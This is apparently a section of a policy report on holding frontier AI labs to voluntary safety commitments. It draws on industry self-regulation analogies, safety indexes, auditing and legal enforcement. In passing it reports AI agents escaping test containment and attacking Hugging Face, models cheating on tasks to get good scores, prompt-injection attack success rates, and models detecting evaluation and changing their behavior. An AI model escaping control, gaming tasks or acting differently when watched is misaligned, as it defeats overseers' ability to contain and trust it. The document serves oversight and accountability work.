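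These audiences can reward only what they can see. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted 31 on improving human feedback, which helps to stop chatbots from offending users, and none on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The counts are what one would expect if labs worried most about failures the public would notice, though feedback research also makes products more useful, and labs don't publish everything.

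### Responsible Care, a pledge without outside checks

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry tried to repair its reputation with a voluntary program called Responsible Care. By 1990 only 14% of the public viewed the industry favorably, down from 30% ten years earlier. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

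The industry's trade association created the program in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Members accepted six codes with over 100 management practices, but each set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

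King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. 130 of those companies were in the program in 1990, and 160 were in 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in its industry.

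Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in their line of business. From 1990 on, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounted for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

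Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after the program began than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders may have turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, so outsiders are unsure which ones to press. Membership could also help a company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The Joint Commitment could likewise make good and bad signatories look alike, since they all accepted the same text and can keep their audits private.

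The industry later tightened the program. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. If that is right, two academics with comparable figures for every company helped bring about improvements that the pledge alone had not.

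### How nuclear operators grade one another

American nuclear operators built a much tougher system, which operates mostly out of public view. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. Every two years, about 20 inspectors, some on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5.

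INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honor that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

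A bad grade also cost operators money, because their mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. The insurer also required every operator to belong to INPO or show it had equivalent oversight.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed INPO. When INPO found serious problems at a site, it told the NRC. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported failings at the Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown, a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

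The commission credits INPO with helping to make plants safer over three decades. But it's hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator belonged, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Safety also partly paid for itself. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

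The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some INPO inspections lacked rigor, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Nukewatch, an advocacy group, cites a 1991 report by congressional investigators to argue that INPO's confidential reports have left the public with less information.

Peer pressure alone can't explain why INPO apparently did better than Responsible Care, because both programs relied on it. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could press the laggards. The commission credits this pressure for Responsible Care's success, but King and Lenox's data show little success, at least up to 1996. INPO's executives had more evidence to use when pressing their peers, because inspectors had visited every site and graded it on the same scale. The insurer and the NRC could then act on a bad result.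 King and Lenox suspect that sanctions from "informed outsiders" made the difference.

INPO would be difficult to copy for AI. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, pointed out in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that nuclear utilities compete little, use almost identical technology and have no trade secrets to protect from one another. Frontier labs compete fiercely and guard their methods. Even in nuclear power, newcomers are less willing to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had entered INPO's program for suppliers.

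The NRC's chairman has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. If the agency reduces its oversight too much, it will weaken one of the threats that made INPO's grades matter.

### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing AI labs have to a public grade. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The Future of Life Institute collected company documents, news reports, test results and answers to a questionnaire. It then asked seven experts to grade the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and averaged their grades.

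| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, among other things. It may have wanted a better grade, but new laws in Europe and some American states were also about to require more documentation. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, didn't return the questionnaire. Answering counts toward the grade, but a lab that no longer cares about its grade loses little by not answering.

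The index is of limited use for judging whether a lab keeps its word. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. Some indicators concern a company's opinions, such as whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Small differences in grade also mean little. The published report even gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

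The index also comes out too rarely to keep up with events. The summer edition uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Future of Life Institute still had that edition on its home page in early December. A company that used the index to choose a supplier in the autumn would have found nothing in it about the year's worst incidents.

Anyone who relies on reputation should worry about its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. If the leading labs all weaken their promises together, their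 ranking may not change, and a customer who wants a firm promise to pause has no better lab to choose.

### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

Customers did not abandon OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In mid-August The Business Times put the company's annualized revenue at over $40 billion, and by the end of September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Investors also seemed calm. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The later revenue figure is uncertain, and the $1.4 trillion is only the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

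Reputation could still matter despite these numbers, because demand for AI was growing so fast that it could have hidden a large loss. Suppose a lab's revenue would have grown from $40 billion to $70 billion without an incident, and the incident drove away 10% of that business. The lab would still report $63 billion, an increase of more than half. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar customers who did and didn't know about the incident, or similar labs with and without an incident, and account for new models released in the same months. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

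Customers also had few alternatives with a clean record. A business that left OpenAI over the attack might have moved to Anthropic, whose models had also escaped from tests.

Staff applied pressure more openly in a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that the letter had some influence, but the summer's incidents could have persuaded him without it. Labs compete for a small number of top researchers, so they have good reason to take such a letter seriously even when sales are rising.

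### Pledges that spread and pledges that replace laws

The best recent evidence that a public pledge puts pressure on rivals also comes from September. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. By December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing what thezvi called "at least some form" of this in the newsletter *AI #197*. No law required either company to do it. By then Amodei had published a second essay describing further steps Anthropic had taken alone, which gives its rivals more to match.

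The same pressure can also weaken promises. Some labs that retreated from their pledges to pause made those pledges conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. That condition is reasonable, since a lab that pauses alone may lose the race. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Without those details, nobody can show that a lab has broken its promise.

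A more serious danger is that officials accept a pledge instead of passing a law. The commission describes two cases. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The agency's chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of material containing coal ash.

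It is less clear that pledges have delayed AI legislation. The Trump administration already opposed binding safety mandates before the labs signed the Joint Commitment, and proposals in Congress have become stricter since then. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a lab could release an advanced model. None of the bills has passed, however, and a legislator who opposes them can still argue that the labs already police themselves.

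### What reputation needs in order to work

Reputation can separate careful labs from careless ones only if someone measures them all the same way. The startup Gray Swan took a step toward this in late 2026 with a public tracker covering 17 safety benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models differ greatly in how often they cheat to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

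On another benchmark, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A customer can use such figures to choose a model for a particular job, but they aren't enough to judge a whole lab. They also don't cover how a lab runs its internal tests, and a failure in running such tests led to the attack on Hugging Face.

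Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it is releasing 12 benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, one of the companies it evaluates, so other testers should check its results.

Outsiders also have to learn about failures quickly. The public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face, not from OpenAI, and might have waited much longer if the agents had broken into a company that preferred to keep quiet. Voluntary disclosure puts honest labs at a disadvantage. Anthropic has reported four incidents, and a lab that never looked for any would appear to have a better record. If customers avoid labs that report problems, they give every lab a reason to report less. A legal duty to report within a fixed time, such as the 48 hours that House Democrats have requested, would reduce this disadvantage, though regulators would still have to catch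 labs that ignored it.

Even well-informed people have little influence over a lab if they can't switch to another one. A company that has built its software around one lab's models may need months to replace them. A patient whose hospital uses a model usually has no say in the choice. Governments and other large buyers have more power because they can ask for audit results before they award a contract, and choose another lab if the results are poor.

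Following INPO's example, labs could start by giving comparable grades in confidence to insurers, large customers and a regulator. Labs would be more willing to share sensitive details with these audiences than with the public, and each audience could penalize a lab that did badly. The public would still have to trust the people who saw the grades, so the regulator should at least publish which labs had passed and what it had done about the others.

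## Writing commitments that can be checked and enforced

Insurers, customers and regulators can penalize a lab for breaking a promise only if they can tell that it has done so, which depends largely on how the promise is worded. A lab that promises to "test its models thoroughly before release" can decide for itself what counts as thorough, which models the promise covers and when a release has taken place.

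### What a checkable commitment contains

A commitment that outsiders can check and enforce has eight elements:

1. The actor, meaning the company that makes the promise and any related company that could do the work instead.
2. The act, in words that two readers would understand the same way.
3. The systems covered, including whether the promise applies to models that the company only tests or uses internally.
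4. A deadline, or a trigger such as a test result or an incident.
5. The evidence that the company will publish.
6. A judge, who decides whether the company kept the promise.
7. The consequence if it didn't.
8. A rule for changing the promise.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Voluntary commitments most often lack the last two. A lab that publishes a long safety report, for example, may meet only the first.

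Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior. Test scores alone are therefore weak evidence, and labs should also promise to provide evidence of their own conduct, such as incident reports.

### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

The 2023 White House commitments had no test for compliance, so Wang, Huang and colleagues created one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The full team then settled any disagreements.

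The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple had the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, including Meta and Nvidia, which both later signed the Joint Commitment. (The paper gives 22.9% in one passage, but the company scores it lists can only produce 17%.)

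These scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, but the company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a lab has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so the 17% may reflect secrecy more than failure to keep the commitments.

High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, since nobody knows what they would have done otherwise.

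The rate at which the two scorers disagreed may be the most useful number for anyone drafting a commitment. They gave different answers in 117 of 480 cases, about a quarter, even though the questions were yes-or-no. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous wording.

The promises also covered too few models. The July 2023 version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind its rivals could have released one model after another without the promises applying to any of them. The September version compared a new model with the company's own best one. This extended the promises to companies behind the frontier, but still left out any model that only matched the company's previous best.

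Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. A commitment should state its specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should fit the companies that sign, because a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights to protect. Companies should also publish enough for the public to verify what they did, for example in a report six months after signing.

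The Joint Commitment does best on the second recommendation, because it targets companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it requires no public report. It is too early for a study of the Joint Commitment like the Wang study, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. The AI Safety Index is more recent than the Wang study, but it grades labs on safety in general and doesn't systematically assess whether they kept particular promises.

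### The auditor clause, rewritten

Under the Joint Commitment, as The Tribune quotes it, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". According to AI Central, the 308-word document uses "should" throughout.

The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety", which is a different job from checking a company's controls. A lab could meet the deadline by signing a contract for either job, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

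The middle column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a complete, checkable version of the clause. Its dates and amounts are illustrative.

| Element | Promise | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lab, together with any affiliate that trains or runs its models, | Moving the work to a company that never signed |
| Act | will have an outside auditor test whether each control in its published safety framework works | An audit that consists of reading the lab's policies |
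| Systems covered | for every model it has trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including unreleased models, | Auditing the products while a more dangerous model runs in the laboratory |
| Deadline and trigger | by 31 March 2027, every year after that, and within 60 days of discovering that a model has entered an outside system without permission. | Endless preparation, or relying on an old audit after a new incident |
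| Evidence | Within 30 days of receiving each audit, the lab will publish the auditor's name, the tests, the result for each control and a list of anything it withheld. | Announcing a "successful" audit that was narrow or found serious faults |
| Judge | A panel that the lab does not choose will decide whether it has kept this promise. | The lab interpreting its own words |
| Consequence | If the panel finds a breach, a bank will release $50 million that the lab has deposited to a fund for victims of AI incidents. | A breach that costs the lab only some bad publicity |
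| Change | The lab may weaken this promise only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons, and not for models already in training. | Dropping the promise just before it becomes expensive |

Some of these additions respond to past events. Musk signed for xAI, but the White House now lists SpaceX, so it matters which company owes the audit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI model, which an audit of released products would have missed. The 10²⁶-operation threshold is the one California uses to define a frontier model.

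Specifying the tests also helps honest auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues for rules that would stop firms that don't do the work properly from undercutting those that do.

Applying the clause still takes judgment, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a control works. The trigger could also give labs a reason to stop looking for incidents, since a lab with dozens of incidents would need dozens of audits. The panel should therefore be able to accept one audit for several similar cases. A lab could also keep every precise promise while ignoring a danger that nobody had listed, so a general promise to act carefully is worth having alongside the precise ones, even though outsiders can't easily check it.

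### When a lab changes its promise

Labs need some freedom to change their commitments, because a safeguard designed for last year's models may not suit this year's. But others can't rely on a promise that a lab can drop whenever it likes. Anthropic faced this problem with its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities.

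Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the safeguards the company plans to build, and on Risk Reports about its models.

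Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful labs set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this argument.

Critics concluded that a lab's promise to stop lasts only until stopping becomes expensive. The newsletter Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is also hard to check, because outsiders can't see how far Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of its rivals'. Without a fixed point at which the lab must stop, the danger can grow a little with each model without the lab ever having to decide whether to stop.

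Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would have achieved little. But employees, customers and lawmakers had relied on the pledge for more than two years, and the company could have avoided some of the damage by stating the condition at the start. A promise to pause unless a competitor releases a comparable model without the same safeguards is weaker than an unconditional one, but a lab in a race might keep it.

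A notice period would give people time to respond to a change. With 90 days' notice, a policy announced on 24 February could not have taken effect until 25 May. Before then, customers could have asked for guarantees in their contracts and lawmakers could have held hearings. The delay should apply only when a lab weakens a promise, so that labs can still add safeguards immediately after an incident. Version 3.0 dropped one promise and added others, so the rule would have to apply to each promise separately. Otherwise, a lab could describe any retreat as part of a general improvement.

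Requiring an outsider's consent to changes is stronger. Anthropic's earlier policy called for its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. But a lab that only has to consult an outsider can ignore the advice. An outside body with a veto could stop a lab from abandoning a promise for commercial reasons, though it might also refuse sensible changes for fear of being blamed for a later accident. Letting that body delay a change for six months, instead of vetoing it, might be a reasonable compromise.

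The least demanding option is to make a lab publish its reasons for changing a commitment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to do this within 30 days of making a material change to their safety frameworks. This requirement doesn't stop a lab from making the change, but it at least lets outsiders check the reasons. For example, if a lab says a competitor forced it to act, they can look at what the competitor was doing.

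### Deception law

A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company uses it to win customers, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

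Suppose a lab tells business customers that a person approves every connection its test agents make to the internet. If the lab's logs contain thousands of unapproved connections, the FTC can compare the claim with the facts, and the claim would probably have mattered to a customer worried about security. If the lab says only that its controls are "robust", the FTC has to establish what a reasonable customer would have understood by that. Courts usually dismiss such general praise as puffery, meaning claims that no sensible buyer relies on. The Joint Commitment's phrase "operating as intended" is no easier to check, because the lab decides what it intended.

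Promises about the future are harder to enforce than claims about the present. A lab that meant to hire an auditor when it promised to, and later changed its mind, did not lie. But the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, as in its 2011 case against Facebook. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its privacy practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

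A lab would be unlikely to face such a penalty for a first offense, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for deception until the company has violated an order. The order itself might be more useful than a fine, because it could turn a lab's voluntary promise into a legal duty, typically for 20 years.

The FTC is already investigating the labs. On 30 September, the day after the signing, a senior official confirmed an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards.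 It would need both to compare what the labs told customers with what they did.

*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Trump and the FTC's chairman have both emphasized strict enforcement of existing laws. That makes the FTC more likely to act on a lab's broken promise, although many of its investigations end without a case.

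On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's assurances were claims about what it was already doing, so a court can compare them with the company's records.

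Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise. He wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

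The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If each of those 80 times counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. But a court can count misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had distributed so many misleading materials.

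The case also shows why a commitment should specify what evidence the lab will publish. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If so, even an attorney general with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened.

### Investors, customers and other signatories

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about safety. In a typical securities fraud case, they have to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it knew the truth or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

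Securities law compensates shareholders, not the people the company hurt, and it does so only if the shares lose value. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was trying to raise money at a higher valuation, so its investors would have had trouble proving a loss. The legal risk will be greater if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because buyers in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company knew it was false.

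A contract is the most direct way to make a promise binding. For example, a hospital could require a lab to publish an audit by 31 March, and reserve the right to cancel and get a refund if the lab doesn't. The hospital should write the refund into the contract because courts normally award only the loss a customer can prove, which might be nothing if the lab skipped the audit but no accident followed. Courts also refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is plainly a punishment, so the $50 million in the rewritten clause would have to be a defensible estimate of the harm from a breach, or be authorized by statute.

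Promises in federal contracts can carry larger penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about meeting an important contract term in order to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. Employees can bring the case and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. If an AI contract required safety tests, the lab's employees would be the people most likely to know that it had skipped them, and they could be rewarded for suing. But officials can also use contracts to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

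The other signatories could also expel a lab that broke its commitments, although the Joint Commitment has no procedure for doing so. Expulsion hurts a lab only if membership gives it something valuable. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include most of the leading American labs, could stop sharing information about threats with a member it expelled.

Antitrust law limits an industry group's ability to expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, but suggested that the answer could differ if the group controlled something members needed in order to compete. Expulsion is therefore legally safest when it does the expelled company the least harm. Money may also help explain why the chemical industry's association had not expelled any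 Responsible Care member for falling short, since trade associations depend on members' fees.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than the other methods because it directly penalizes a lab for breaking its own published safety rules. Frontier developers with yearly revenue of over $500 million have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). They largely write the framework themselves, but they then have to follow it. If they don't, the state's Attorney General can ask a court to fine them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation.

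The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking this law. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

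The later accusations concern a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. Under it, OpenAI would rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks, but the Midas Project says that document has no separate category for loss of control. A lab with overlapping frameworks should state which one takes precedence.

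The law also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may be why Bonta turned to older laws. The fines are small too. In August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, so it earned $1 million about every 13 minutes. A lab risks more from repeated violations, or from other claimants using the state's findings against it.

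### The legal risk of being precise

All these methods work best against precise statements, so a lab that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that behaves the same way but makes vague promises. A lab that says nothing may be safest, since the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't use the main rule against securities fraud to sue over pure silence. If a lab breaks its own precise safety rule and someone is hurt in an accident, the injured person can also cite that failure as evidence of carelessness.

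As an example with invented figures, suppose a lab plans to hire an auditor whatever it promises. If it promises a precise date and scope, it has a 10% chance each year of missing some detail, and each breach costs an average of $200 million in penalties, settlements and legal fees. If it promises only "robust independent assessment", the chance that anyone can prove a breach falls to 1% a year. The expected cost is $20 million a year for the precise promise and $2 million for the vague one. Unless rewards from customers or regulators make precision worth at least $18 million a year to the lab, its lawyers will recommend the vague wording.

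A narrow statutory safe harbor could remove most of this difference. It would protect a lab from penalties and lawsuits over a broken promise if the breach was not deliberate and the lab reported it within 30 days and corrected it. If four fifths of the lab's breaches qualified, the expected cost of the precise promise would fall to $4 million, compared with $2 million for the vague one. SB 53 already has a limited protection of this kind, because its ban on misleading statements exempts statements a lab made reasonably and in good faith.

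The protection should cover only the broken promise. If an agent damages someone's computers, the owner should still be able to sue over the damage and use the broken promise as evidence. The lab would still have a financial reason to prevent accidents. The statute should also deny protection for repeated breaches of the same promise, since a lab could otherwise miss every deadline and stay protected by reporting each failure on time.

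Legislators could also make vague wording riskier for labs. When a contract term is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it. If California had applied the same principle to safety frameworks, OpenAI would probably have lost the argument over "in conjunction with", and would have had a strong reason to define the phrase beforehand. Labs might respond by promising less, so the rule would work only if the law also set out what a framework must contain. SB 53 already lists subjects a framework must cover, but it lets labs decide how specific to be about most of them.

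## Choosing auditors and giving them access

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. Each company can choose its own auditor, negotiate the fee and decide what the auditor may see. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an audit on those terms was thorough or nearly worthless.

### What an auditor examines

Outsiders have mostly checked AI by testing models. An evaluator gives a model questions or tasks to measure a capability, such as hacking, or to look for bad behavior, such as lying. If the model is good at hacking, the lab can postpone the release or train the model to refuse hacking requests. But a model may behave differently once people are using it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, warned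 that evaluators may learn little from tests about how a model behaves in other settings.

An audit covers the company as well as its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous outside verification of a lab's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need access to information that the public can't see. They would examine:

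- the models, including those the lab uses only internally
- security, such as who could copy the model weights
- internal controls, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system
- decisions, such as what managers knew when they approved a release

Testing finished models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the failure was in how OpenAI contained its own experiment. An auditor examining the whole company could have asked what separated the agents from the internet and who would notice if that separation failed.

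Labs change their models and software constantly, so an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, at regular intervals. They would return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes daily.

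### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the lab provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. This requires deeper access, which can include the inner workings of models, training records, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

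The table applies the levels to an invented claim by a lab that its test agents can't reach the internet. The entries are illustrative.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The test system and the lab's description of it | Obvious faults, if the description is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Network settings, incident logs and interviews with engineers | Most honest mistakes, and written rules that nobody follows |
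| AAL-3 | Records from across the company, with few assumptions left unchecked | Most omissions, but not a determined deception |
| AAL-4 | Independent ways to detect altered logs or hidden computers | Any deception serious enough to change the conclusion |

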